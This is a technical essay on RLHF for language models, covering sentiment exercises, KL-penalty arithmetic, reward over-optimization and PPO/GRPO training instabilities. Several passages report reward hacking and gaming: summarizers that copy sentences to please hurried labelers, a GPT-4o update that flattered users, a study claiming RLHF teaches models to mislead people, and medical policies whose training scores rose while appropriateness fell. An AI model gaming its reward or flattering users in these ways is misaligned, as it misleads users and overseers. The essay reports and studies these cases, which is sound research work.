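| Ziegler and colleagues | Sentiment | Description | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model against the original | 88% | 86% | 96% | 91% |
| More labels against fewer | 52% (20,000 against 5,000) | 53% (20,000 against 5,000) | 40% (60,000 against 30,000) | 62% (60,000 against 30,000) |
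| Fresh labels during training against labels collected once | 50% | 52% | 64% | 65% |

For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Quadrupling that number or collecting fresh labels made almost no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples, as earlier research had shown. That explanation fits the objection well. The reward model had little to learn because the underlying network already represented the quality people were judging.

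The summarization experiments used up to 60,000 labels, and collecting fresh labels during training improved the results on both datasets. The policy trained on labels collected once often wrote inaccurate summaries. For Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues say in their introduction that labelers preferred summaries from the policy trained on fresh labels 71 percent of the time, but their results table gives 64 percent.

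The better policy copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news, skipping greetings and other preamble. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers". Labelers preferred its summaries to human ones in 96 percent of cases for Reddit and 84 percent for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries and, by a slight margin, to the model's.

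Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and judged 26 and 29 of the copying model's to be accurate, compared with 6 and 6 of the original model's. A version first trained on human summaries copied far less, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so the policy had learned a reliable way to satisfy them.

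Truthfulness cannot explain why labelers rated the copies so far above human summaries. The researchers suspected that some workers checked mainly for copied text, which is quick to do, and that quality control had missed it. The agreement rates, though based on small samples, fit the idea that workers shared a shortcut the researchers did not. On Reddit posts, two labelers picked the same summary 46 percent of the time, but a labeler and a researcher did so only 38 percent of the time. On sentiment, two labelers agreed 38 percent of the time, while a labeler and a researcher agreed 44 percent of the time.

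A student doing the film-review exercise doesn't have to deal with tired workers who take shortcuts, and no one asks whether the classifier's idea of quality is the right one. Hugging Face's reproduction also stopped short of the full summarization results, because the team found the training slow and "brittle". One run took almost four days, at about $31 an hour. The reward rose, but the samples did not show the smart copying that OpenAI had described, and the team thought the policy had overfitted.

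#### How far the objection reaches

*PITA* calls aligning a model to sentiment "inherently difficult" in explaining why a rival method with direct access to the classifier did better than methods that had to learn the same preference from pairs of texts. Learning a reward from comparisons can take a great deal of data even for sentiment, and the classroom version leaves out that part of RLHF.

In the RLHF Book, Lambert describes post-training in general as "extracting potential by amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". If he is right, training an assistant is also largely selection, making existing abilities more frequent and reliable, and the film-review exercise differs from it in degree. The behavior wanted in an assistant may be rarer, take many steps, and be harder for a judge to recognize.

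Lambert also cautions against reading too much into small experiments. He discusses the claim that alignment mostly teaches a model a format and so could succeed with few examples. He writes that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of tests, but the gains do not always extend to harder abilities. Similarly, readers could mistake the success of 5,000 comparisons in teaching cheerful prose for evidence that so few would be enough to teach harder abilities.

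### Collecting preference data once or repeatedly

The 2019 results support collecting preference data once, before reinforcement learning starts, for style tasks, but count against it for summarization. The strength of this evidence is less certain, because the team could do only a few runs with human labelers. On news articles, fresh labels raised the score on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by about 3 points, but Ziegler and colleagues warned that runs varied considerably and that this gap might be "largely noise". Human judgments were noisy too. On Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000 by 60 to 40. If doubling the labels can appear to do that much harm, a win of 64 to 36 from a single pair of runs is only moderate evidence, though the agreement between the two datasets strengthens it.

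Later studies have examined a related question with more control, comparing offline training, which uses a fixed set of response pairs, with online training, which uses new responses that the policy writes as it learns. Ziegler and colleagues used the same terms, but in these later studies a fixed reward model normally judges the new responses and no person supplies further labels. By that definition the film-review exercise is online, even though its classifier never changes.

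In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that online training clearly outperformed offline training. Neither the range nor the quality of the texts in the fixed dataset could explain the gap. The offline policies became better at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing good ones.

This is puzzling, because a fixed reward model contains no information beyond the human choices that trained it, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that under ideal conditions the two approaches should produce equally good policies. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models, using DPO with the same settings and number of updates in both arms. For the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each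 post, and a reward model trained on the original human choices picked the best and the worst as a new pair. GPT-4o judged the online policies clearly better over three repetitions.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online arm barely changed the result, so the benefit did not seem to come from extra samples. The explanation that survived their tests is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the human choices, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by such a rule. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

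If that is correct, fresh samples should help less when it is easy to write a good answer. This would fit the results in which DPO beat PPO on film reviews but lost on dialogue and programming, where it trained on a fixed dataset. It fits less well with Rafailov and colleagues' tests, in which DPO also beat PPO on Reddit summaries. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, an iterated form of DPO scored between ordinary DPO and PPO.

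The advantage of fresh samples also varies with model size. *Aletheia* (2026) compares DPO on fixed data with GRPO on fresh samples for training models to judge computer code. On a test of choosing the best of several candidate solutions, GRPO led by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion. Judging code is very different from chatting, but the result suggests that someone working with a small model could overestimate how much fresh samples help a larger one.

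None of these studies collected new human judgments during training, so current practice is the better guide on that question. Lambert writes that teams want comparisons between responses from the model they are training, or from close relatives of it, because every model has its own writing habits and a reward model is more robust on familiar ones. Teams usually buy this data in weekly batches. A small contract lasts about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and buyers often discard much of the early data because its quality is poor. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Ziegler and colleagues recommended a similar approach after trouble with continuous labeling, where a bug in any one part could stop the whole system and bad workers were discovered too late. They proposed collecting a batch, training the policy against a frozen reward model, then collecting another batch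 from the new policy and repeating the process.

Lambert concedes that the need for such data is "not well documented". He infers it partly from technical reports, such as those on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude, that describe several rounds of RLHF. In *Lecture 8*, he adds that people's preferences shift with time and context, which is a problem for anyone who keeps training on labels collected once. Yet many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI judgments or an existing reward model instead. The Amazon team behind Rufus-Air did so and still saw gains in a short final stage.

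The classroom expectation is therefore reasonable for a narrow matter of style or a brief run against a broad reward model, but risky for a long run on a task where the policy can move toward text its judges have never seen. No public evidence settles how often a team should collect new labels.

### The case against the reward alone

The exercise simplifies RLHF in two ways: it uses a small model, and it uses a sentiment classifier as the reward. A third view is that only the classifier does harm. Nobody appears to have published this argument about the film-review exercise, but it is easy to assemble from existing work.

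In ordinary RLHF, what the reward model measures differs from what people want. Over-optimization happens when the policy keeps raising the measured score after the text has stopped getting better for people. To see it, an experimenter needs both a reward to train on and a separate standard to judge by. The film-review exercise uses one classifier for both. A higher score is therefore an improvement by definition, and a student who suspects otherwise has only personal taste to go on, however large the model is.

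On this argument, small models can show the subtler problems. The smart copiers of 2019 ran on a version of GPT-2 with fewer than a billion parameters. They wrote fluent, mostly accurate text that pleased its judges for reasons the researchers had not intended. To produce and detect this problem, the researchers had to learn a reward from fallible people and check the results independently, but they did not need a large model.

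In the same experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also compared two rewards for continuing stories in a positive way. They trained one policy on the score of a classifier that had learned from product reviews, and another on a reward model that had learned from 5,000 human choices. Labelers preferred the second policy in 77 percent of cases. The comparison was not quite even, because the classifier had been trained on reviews rather than fiction, and the labelers came from the same pool of workers as the people who had supplied the 5,000 choices. The result still shows how much a sentiment score can miss about what people mean by a positive story.

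A similar dispute concerns an earlier paper's report that RLHF teaches language models to mislead people. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, researchers inspected the paper's code, reran its experiments and thought it plausible that much of the effect came from an unrealistic setup. In one test, the model answered questions about a story, but the reward model received only the question, the possible answers and the model's argument. Without the story, the reward model could not properly reward correct answers and probably rewarded plausible arguments instead. The model being trained also rarely received enough of the story to answer correctly. The researchers attributed the behavior to the information available in training and did not blame the model's size.

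A course could still use a model that fits on one graphics card, but train a reward model on comparisons and hold back a better judge for the final test. The reward model would then be a proxy that can fail, and students could use the judge to find out when it does. A later section covers experiments of this kind.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different predictions about chat models. If the exercise is a small version of RLHF, the KL penalty should also be the main restraint on a chat model, and only the best value of its coefficient should change. If sentiment is too easy a task, the penalty matters so much in the exercise because the policy reaches a high score almost at once and can then raise it only by exaggerating. On a harder task, the same penalty might hold back useful learning, or training might end before the penalty has much effect. If the exercise misleads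 only because of its reward, a small model with a learned reward should behave more like a chat model than the film-review policy does.

They also differ on where a run is likely to go wrong. A student who has debugged PPO on film reviews has learned to read value loss, entropy and the clip fraction, and these skills should transfer to any team that uses PPO. But the OpenAI team's worst difficulties with summarization came from its labelers and the system that collected their judgments, and the exercise has neither.

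The views differ most on reward hacking. Students who see it as strings of praise or repeated words may expect to catch it by reading a few samples. The copied summaries would have passed such an inspection, at least by the people paid to judge them. A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o also passed at first, though it made the model validate almost anything users said. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

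The remaining disagreement is about whether a better classroom task would help. Someone who thinks small models can only be taught to select among familiar behaviors would expect little improvement, while someone who blames the sentiment reward would expect a learned reward and an independent judge to correct most of the wrong lessons with little extra effort.

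## How soon the KL penalty limits training

In the sentiment exercise, a film-review policy can become reliably positive after moving less than one nat from its reference model. The KL penalty therefore mostly limits later changes, as the policy makes positive reviews more extreme and may start producing gibberish. A chat model may need to learn a behavior that its reference model almost never shows, in answers about fifty times as long, under a reward with a different scale. Each of these differences changes how soon the penalty limits training, and a developer can estimate each effect before training starts.

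### The best policy and the largest useful drift

For a single prompt x, training with the penalty tries to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, ρ)

where E_π is the average over responses that the policy π writes, and KL(π, ρ) is its divergence from the reference model ρ. Ziegler and colleagues gave the form of the best policy in 2019, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a short proof. It starts from a candidate:

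π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r, as in the derivation of DPO, and putting the result into J makes the reference model cancel out, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. Training with the penalty therefore moves the policy toward π*. Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. The coefficient β sets how much the evidence counts. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out, removing the penalty amounts to an infinitely strong update.

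The same objective limits how far a policy can usefully move. The reference model has no divergence from itself, so its value of J is just its mean reward. A trained policy does at least as well only if its gain in mean reward covers the penalty:

KL(π, ρ) ≤ (E_π[r] − E_ρ[r]) / β

If the reward lies between 0 and 1, training can raise it by at most 1. With β at 0.2, a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model exceeds 5 nats therefore scores lower on the penalized objective than the starting model does.

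Because of this limit, students cannot safely copy a coefficient from one run to another. The model that sarimahsan101 trained with a probability as the reward gained 0.61 in mean reward, enough to offset the penalty on about 3 nats of KL at a coefficient of 0.2. The run's KL target was 6 nats, so the coefficient would have to fall to about 0.1 for the gain to offset the penalty at that target. In the TRL example, which uses the raw logit as the reward, the mean rose by 1.53, enough to offset the penalty on 7.7 nats at the same coefficient.

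Reward models differ even more. Chang and colleagues scored public preference data with the model that later supplied their RLHF reward. In HH-RLHF, the responses people had chosen averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. In HelpSteer3, the averages were 9.60 and 2.95. A policy that moved from the average rejected score to the average chosen score would gain 4.2 points on HH-RLHF and 6.7 on HelpSteer3. With β at 0.2, those gains would offset the KL penalty on 21 and 33 nats.

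Many developers rescale the reward, which again changes the meaning of β. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the reference model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of GRPO that divides the rewards, but not the KL term, by the group's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the rewards become ten times as large, which has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

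### What a rare behavior costs

Suppose the reference model shows some behavior with probability p and the trained policy shows it with probability g. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence into a part for the shift between good and bad responses, a part for changes among the good ones and a part for changes among the bad ones. None of these can be negative, so the shift between good and bad sets a minimum:

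KL(π, ρ) ≥ g ln(g/p) + (1 − g) ln[(1 − g)/(1 − p)]

When g is 1, the minimum KL divergence is ln(1/p), the value given earlier for writing only the good responses in their original proportions. Dymetman proves that every other policy that always shows the behavior has a higher KL divergence.

The next table applies this to a reward of 1 for the behavior and 0 otherwise. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the behavior by exp(1/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.2.

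| Probability under the reference model | Least KL to show it always | Least KL to show it 90% of the time | How often the best policy shows it at β = 0.2 | β at which the best policy shows it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 nats | 0.37 nats | 99.3% | 0.46 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 3.8 nats | 60% | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 12.1 nats | 0.015% | 0.062 |

Positive film reviews belong in the first row if about half of GPT-2's continuations are already positive. Making all of them positive incurs a KL penalty of only 0.14 points of reward at a coefficient β of 0.2, and the TRL notebook's KL target is almost nine times the divergence this requires. The policy can use the rest to produce stronger praise, which keeps raising the raw logit used as the reward. A student who changes β is therefore mostly choosing how far the policy may exaggerate a behavior it already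 has, and β seems to control the whole run.

For a one-in-a-million behavior, the same coefficient of 0.2 prevents learning. Even the best possible policy shows the behavior only about once in 6,700 responses, and better tuning of PPO cannot raise that rate. A coefficient of 0.06 would make the behavior worth learning, but the policy would still have to produce an example before PPO could reinforce it.

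Supervised fine-tuning helps with both problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reference model in RLHF is often the fine-tuned model, so what the model learns from example answers no longer counts as drift. If the examples raise a behavior's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence needed to make it universal falls from 13.8 to 4.6 nats. Chang and colleagues say their supervised stage also produced enough early successes for later rewards to reinforce.

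In practice, a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is usually larger than its reward requires. Suppose a film-review policy always writes the same ten-token sentence, and the reference model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in five. The policy's KL divergence is then 16 nats, although 0.69 nats could be enough to achieve the same reward.

Dymetman argues that lowering β can encourage this kind of collapse. The proof of the best policy assumes that any distribution over responses is available, but a network can represent only some of them. When β is small, a policy's score on the objective depends almost entirely on how often it is right. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five possible outputs are correct. One policy is right 93 percent of the time and keeps the three correct outputs in their original proportions. Another is right 98 percent of the time but gives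 a single output 88 percent of its probability. The second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.06. Lowering β thus makes rare behaviors easier to learn but weakens the incentive to keep answers varied.

### How text length changes the numbers

The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each of its tokens. In their experiment with human judgments of sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats per token. At the same rate, an 800-token answer would reach about 333 nats. With β at 0.2, the penalty would be 2 points for the short text and about 67 for the long one.

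A limit of 10 nats would allow an 800-token answer only 0.0125 nats per token. Hugging Face's advice to keep the divergence between 0 and 10 is therefore loose for a 15-token continuation and very strict for an essay. A chat model at 50 nats over 800 tokens has changed much less per token than a film-review policy at 6 nats over 10 tokens.

Multiplying the target by the length is not always right either, because some behaviors depend on a single decision, such as which language to answer in. Such a behavior requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) however long the answer is, where p is the probability that the reference model makes that decision. Other behaviors have to appear throughout the answer. If an answer has 40 sentences, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of being suitably polite under the reference model, making all of them polite requires a KL divergence of at least 40 ×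 0.69, or about 28 nats.

KL readings are also hard to compare across programs, because some sum KL over the tokens and some average it. In the usual setup, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over its tokens. Lambert's sample code in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* sums over tokens. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tracks KL per token. A reading of 0.4 could mean that the policy has barely changed if the program sums, or that KL totals 320 nats over an 800-token answer if it averages.

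Averaging over tokens can also change the strength of the penalty. With a coefficient of 2.5 and a reward between 0 and 1, a program that sums the penalty over a 30-token text permits up to 0.4 nats of KL, while one that averages only the penalty permits up to 12. Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO averages the reward term and the penalty together, which keeps their balance roughly the same as with a sum. Anyone copying a coefficient needs to know the reward's scale, the length of the responses and how the program calculates the KL penalty.

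### The adaptive controller of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing a divergence and letting the program find the coefficient. After each update, their controller computed a relative error e and changed β accordingly:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the raw error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after about 35 updates. If the divergence is too low, β shrinks, which lets the policy diverge more. The team used two million continuations in batches of 1,024, so the controller had nearly 2,000 updates, which was plenty of time to settle.

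The controller removes the dependence on reward scale by raising or lowering β with the rewards. A person has to choose the KL target, so length and the rarity of the desired behavior still matter.

The 2019 KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing, 8 for the mock sentiment task and 10 for the sentiment task that people judged, all for 24-token continuations. Even 6 nats is ample for changing the style of one or two sentences, and 10 nats is enough to select responses that the reference model writes about once in 22,000 attempts. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, the team used fixed coefficients of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, a more than threefold difference within one project.

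Adaptive coefficients have since become less common. According to Lambert, the original PPO paper already had a variant that doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target, and TRL included a controller like the one from 2019 until a rewrite removed it. Lambert says practitioners have moved back to a small fixed coefficient, or have dropped the penalty in many recipes for training reasoning.

### The over-optimization curves of 2022

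Limiting drift is useful only if further drift does harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when that happens. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to raise the proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

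The policies were versions of GPT-3 already trained on human demonstrations, and the prompts covered a broad range of written instructions. In these respects, the experiment was much closer to chat training than exercises with film reviews are. The team used no KL penalty except in one set of runs, so the policy could drift freely from its starting point.

The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold score in reinforcement learning:

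R(d) = d × (a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b are fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b). The second distance is 2.72 times the first, so the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times as large. A run that peaked at 20 nats would have lost its whole gain by about 148 nats. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was the same for proxies of every size, and only b changed. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and more preference data also reduced over-optimization.

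The team made the same measurements for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. The results fit a somewhat different formula, R(d) = d × (a − bd). Reinforcement learning reached its peak at a much higher KL than best-of-n did. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized, so the number of nats that is safe for best-of-n should not be used to set a limit for PPO.

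In the remaining runs, the team varied the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the score settle earlier on the same curve, so it acted much like stopping the run early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

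If that holds generally, a penalty helps only in a run that would otherwise pass the peak, and a developer could stop that run early instead. Gao and colleagues had seen signs that the result might be particularly sensitive to other settings. They also did not know why PPO's clipping, which slows drift indirectly, seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that stopping at a chosen divergence is itself a form of KL regularization. It also infers that the penalized policies must behave differently from the unpenalized ones, despite equal gold scores, because they earned more proxy reward at the same divergence.

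Later research has confirmed the shape of the curve more clearly than the finding about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Over-optimization therefore also occurs outside PPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still calls the 2022 experiments the closest precedent for its work, but notes that they produced no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

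*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives evidence that the route a policy takes can matter as well as its distance from the original reference model. It tests reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference model. If every round reaches its best policy, the policy after i rounds is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(i · r(x, y)/β), which is also the best policy for a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. In RLHF experiments, resets nevertheless did better than starting with a smaller coefficient. They also did better than lowering the coefficient in steps, an advantage the researchers attribute to the penalty keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had proved reliable. When they trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize, waiting longer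 between resets gave a higher gold reward for the same KL.

### Reasoning and agent training

Many recent recipes have little or no penalty for drift from a reference model. Lambert reports that open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, uses a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.05. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model.

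Lambert also shows a run that trained OLMo-2-7B on verifiable rewards with β set to zero. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. One explanation is that a policy learning from its own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty. Staying close may also preserve older skills, since divergence predicts how much a model forgets.

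*Tmax* (2026) trains models to complete tasks in a computer terminal and rewards only the outcome. Lambert, who worked on the project, says the team tested a small KL penalty and found that it made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. The final recipe, which has no KL penalty, raised a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20.5 to 29.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the team kept long runs stable by other means. The trade-off fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a penalty that limits harmful drift also limits the drift that learning requires.

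Chang and colleagues set the penalty separately for each stage of Rufus-Air. They used none for reasoning. For coding, they started with none and added a coefficient of one millionth late in the stage as a safeguard. For web search, where a language model judges the final answer, they used 0.001. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12. With it, entropy rose only to 0.94, and accuracy on held-out questions improved. The penalty kept entropy from growing too fast here, although students usually worry about it falling. They report entropy for both settings but no matching accuracy figures, so the test shows that the penalty gave better control of entropy, but not how it affected search quality.

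Other experiments with small penalties have had mixed results. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily without a penalty and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the rewards came only from measures of the model's own certainty, a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

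These recipes mostly use verifiable rewards or the outcomes of agent tasks. Lambert attributes the penalty's smaller role partly to such rewards being much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. That reason does not apply to ordinary chat, where the score comes from a learned judge whose errors the policy can learn to exploit. The success of GLM-5 or *Tmax* without a penalty is therefore weak evidence that RLHF for chat can do without one.

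### Chat training against a learned judge

Researchers who train chat models against reward models still use the penalty, but with much smaller coefficients than students do. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* trains 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models on general assistant prompts, using coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. It first rescales the rewards by their mean and standard deviation under the initial model. If the penalty sums KL over tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 allows up to 100 nats of KL for a reward gain of one standard deviation. Over an 800-token answer, that is about 0.13 nats per token, less than a third of the rate in the 2019 sentiment experiment. A coefficient twenty times smaller than 0.2 can therefore allow less change per token.

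Even in a fixed setting, the coefficient predicts the result only roughly. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another algorithm on Reddit summaries and on HH, Anthropic's dialogue data. The researchers trained policies with different coefficients and plotted each one's final reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. Reward did not rise steadily with divergence, which they took as a sign of substantial noise in training.

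Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the penalty helps. They trained three models of four to eight billion parameters on general instructions, with smaller language models as judges and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the training judge's scores kept rising while the gold judge's began to fall, matching the 2022 pattern. These runs had no KL penalty by default, because the team had not seen one improve performance. This setup is closer to chat RLHF than the agent recipes, although the gold standard is again a model and not a person.

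*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is the clearest case of a KL penalty stopping learning. Its policies answer medical questions, and a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria. The reward is a weighted sum of the criteria met. The researchers also measured appropriateness with physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The main experiment used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and no KL penalty. Coverage of the ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

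With a KL coefficient of 0.04, appropriateness recovered, but only because the policy stayed close to the untrained model in coverage, appropriateness and answer length. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. When the drop comes this early, stopping sooner or penalizing drift more strongly mainly means forgoing the training. Changing the reward worked better. When the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only if a whole group was satisfied, coverage reached 35.0 and appropriateness 36.8. Both scores were better than with the original reward, though appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's.

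These results count against the idea that a chat developer can repair a poor reward by finding the right β. But they come from small models and automated judges, and they don't show that a large production run should omit the penalty. Rufus-Air is the nearest public example of such a run, but Chang and colleagues give no KL coefficient for its RLHF stage. If Gao and colleagues were right about early stopping, releasing the model from iteration 29 may have provided much of the limit on training that students expect from the penalty.

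## Which instabilities matter

A reinforcement-learning run can fail even with a sound reward and a sensible KL penalty. Small errors feed into later updates until the reward drops or the text degenerates. Students who write PPO for GPT-2 and teams that train much larger models both lose much of their time to such failures, but the causes mostly differ.

### What breaks in a small run

The value network, PPO's critic, causes many of a student's first failures. Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes the standard arrangement, in which the reward model's score counts only at the last token. The 2025 student project credited the score to every token, and the value network's error exploded.

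Correct code can also start badly. Generalized advantage estimation computes the advantage of token t as

A(t) = δ(t) + λ δ(t+1) + λ² δ(t+2) + …

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

where r is the token's reward, V is the network's prediction and λ is usually about 0.95. Each δ measures how far one token changed the expected result. In a 30-token review, the δ of the last token reaches the first token with a weight of 0.95^29, or about 0.23. In an 800-token answer that weight is practically zero, so the first tokens learn only from the network's own later predictions. A chat team that uses PPO therefore depends on its value network even more than a student does. Some teams start the network from a copy of the reward model, and many train it alone for a while before the policy takes its first step.

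Other failures come from details that papers rarely mention. Hugging Face's team found, when rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code, that it "whitens" the rewards in each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The original code used TensorFlow, which computes the variance by dividing by the number of values, n, while PyTorch's function divides by n − 1 by default. For nine sample rewards, the variance is 0.067 in TensorFlow and 0.075 in PyTorch. The difference hardly matters with large minibatches, but it prevents an exact match with the original.

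OpenAI's code also cuts each continuation at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and gives a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without one. The original paper calls this rejection sampling. A student who leaves it out trains on a different reward from the one in the paper. OpenAI also generated text at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random sampling is, and applied the same temperature when computing log probabilities for training. When the Hugging Face team didn't apply it to the log probabilities in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

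The detail that mattered most was in Adam, the optimizer both programs used. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a small constant, epsilon. PyTorch's version in effect multiplies epsilon by √(1 − β₂^t), where t counts the updates. With β₂ at its usual value of 0.999, this makes epsilon about 32 times smaller at the first update, so early steps can be much larger. When the team gave both versions the same recorded data, the largest increase in any token's probability after two epochs was 81 percent with PyTorch's Adam and 23 percent with TensorFlow's. PPO's clipping also applied 4.4 times as often with PyTorch's version. Using TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch removed nearly all of the difference.

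The two optimizers performed about equally well on the smallest GPT-2, but on GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's version produced much larger spikes in KL and reward. With one random seed of the sentiment task, KL reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target of 6. Someone who tested only the small model, or only one seed, could easily have missed the problem.

Lambert considers silent implementation mistakes the hardest bugs in RLHF, because the run continues while the model learns the wrong thing. The code may train on the prompt as well as the response, or attach the score to the last position in a padded row instead of the last token the policy generated. A simple check catches some of these errors. Before the first update on a batch, the policy is identical to the version that generated the batch, so the ratio between their probabilities should be exactly 1 for every token. Students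 who learn to log that ratio, and to repeat a surprising run with another seed, can do the same when they train a chat model.

### Training without a value network

GRPO and the simpler methods descended from REINFORCE have no value network, so a student's work on the value network's loss and initialization does not carry over to them. Lambert estimates that removing the value network also saves about 14 gigabytes of memory for a seven-billion-parameter model. Anyone training with these methods still has to monitor clipping, KL and entropy.

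In GRPO, a group whose responses all get the same reward provides no signal, because every advantage is zero. Code that divides by the group's standard deviation may also divide by zero. Film-review scores almost never tie exactly, but rewards of 0 or 1 often do. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail every attempt in 44 percent of groups of 16. *Tmax*, which trains models to work in a computer terminal, discards such groups and samples more. On one easy dataset, the model eventually succeeded on every attempt at so many tasks that each update needed seven times the minimum number of attempts.

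Value networks may also return for long tasks. *RAGEN* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO on small multi-turn games. PPO collapsed later and performed better on a bandit task and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, probably because its value network gave smoother estimates of reward. GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, where the value of a position is hard to predict. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports GRPO runs that collapsed abruptly on agent tasks. It attributes the collapse partly to GRPO giving every turn the same advantage, however easy or difficult, and returns to PPO with a separate advantage for each turn. Its measurements did not support an initial hypothesis that falling entropy was the cause, and sampling more questions with fewer attempts at each did not prevent the collapse. These agent-training results suggest that a student's experience with value networks could be useful again, though for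 a harder version of the problem.

### Two programs that disagree about the same text

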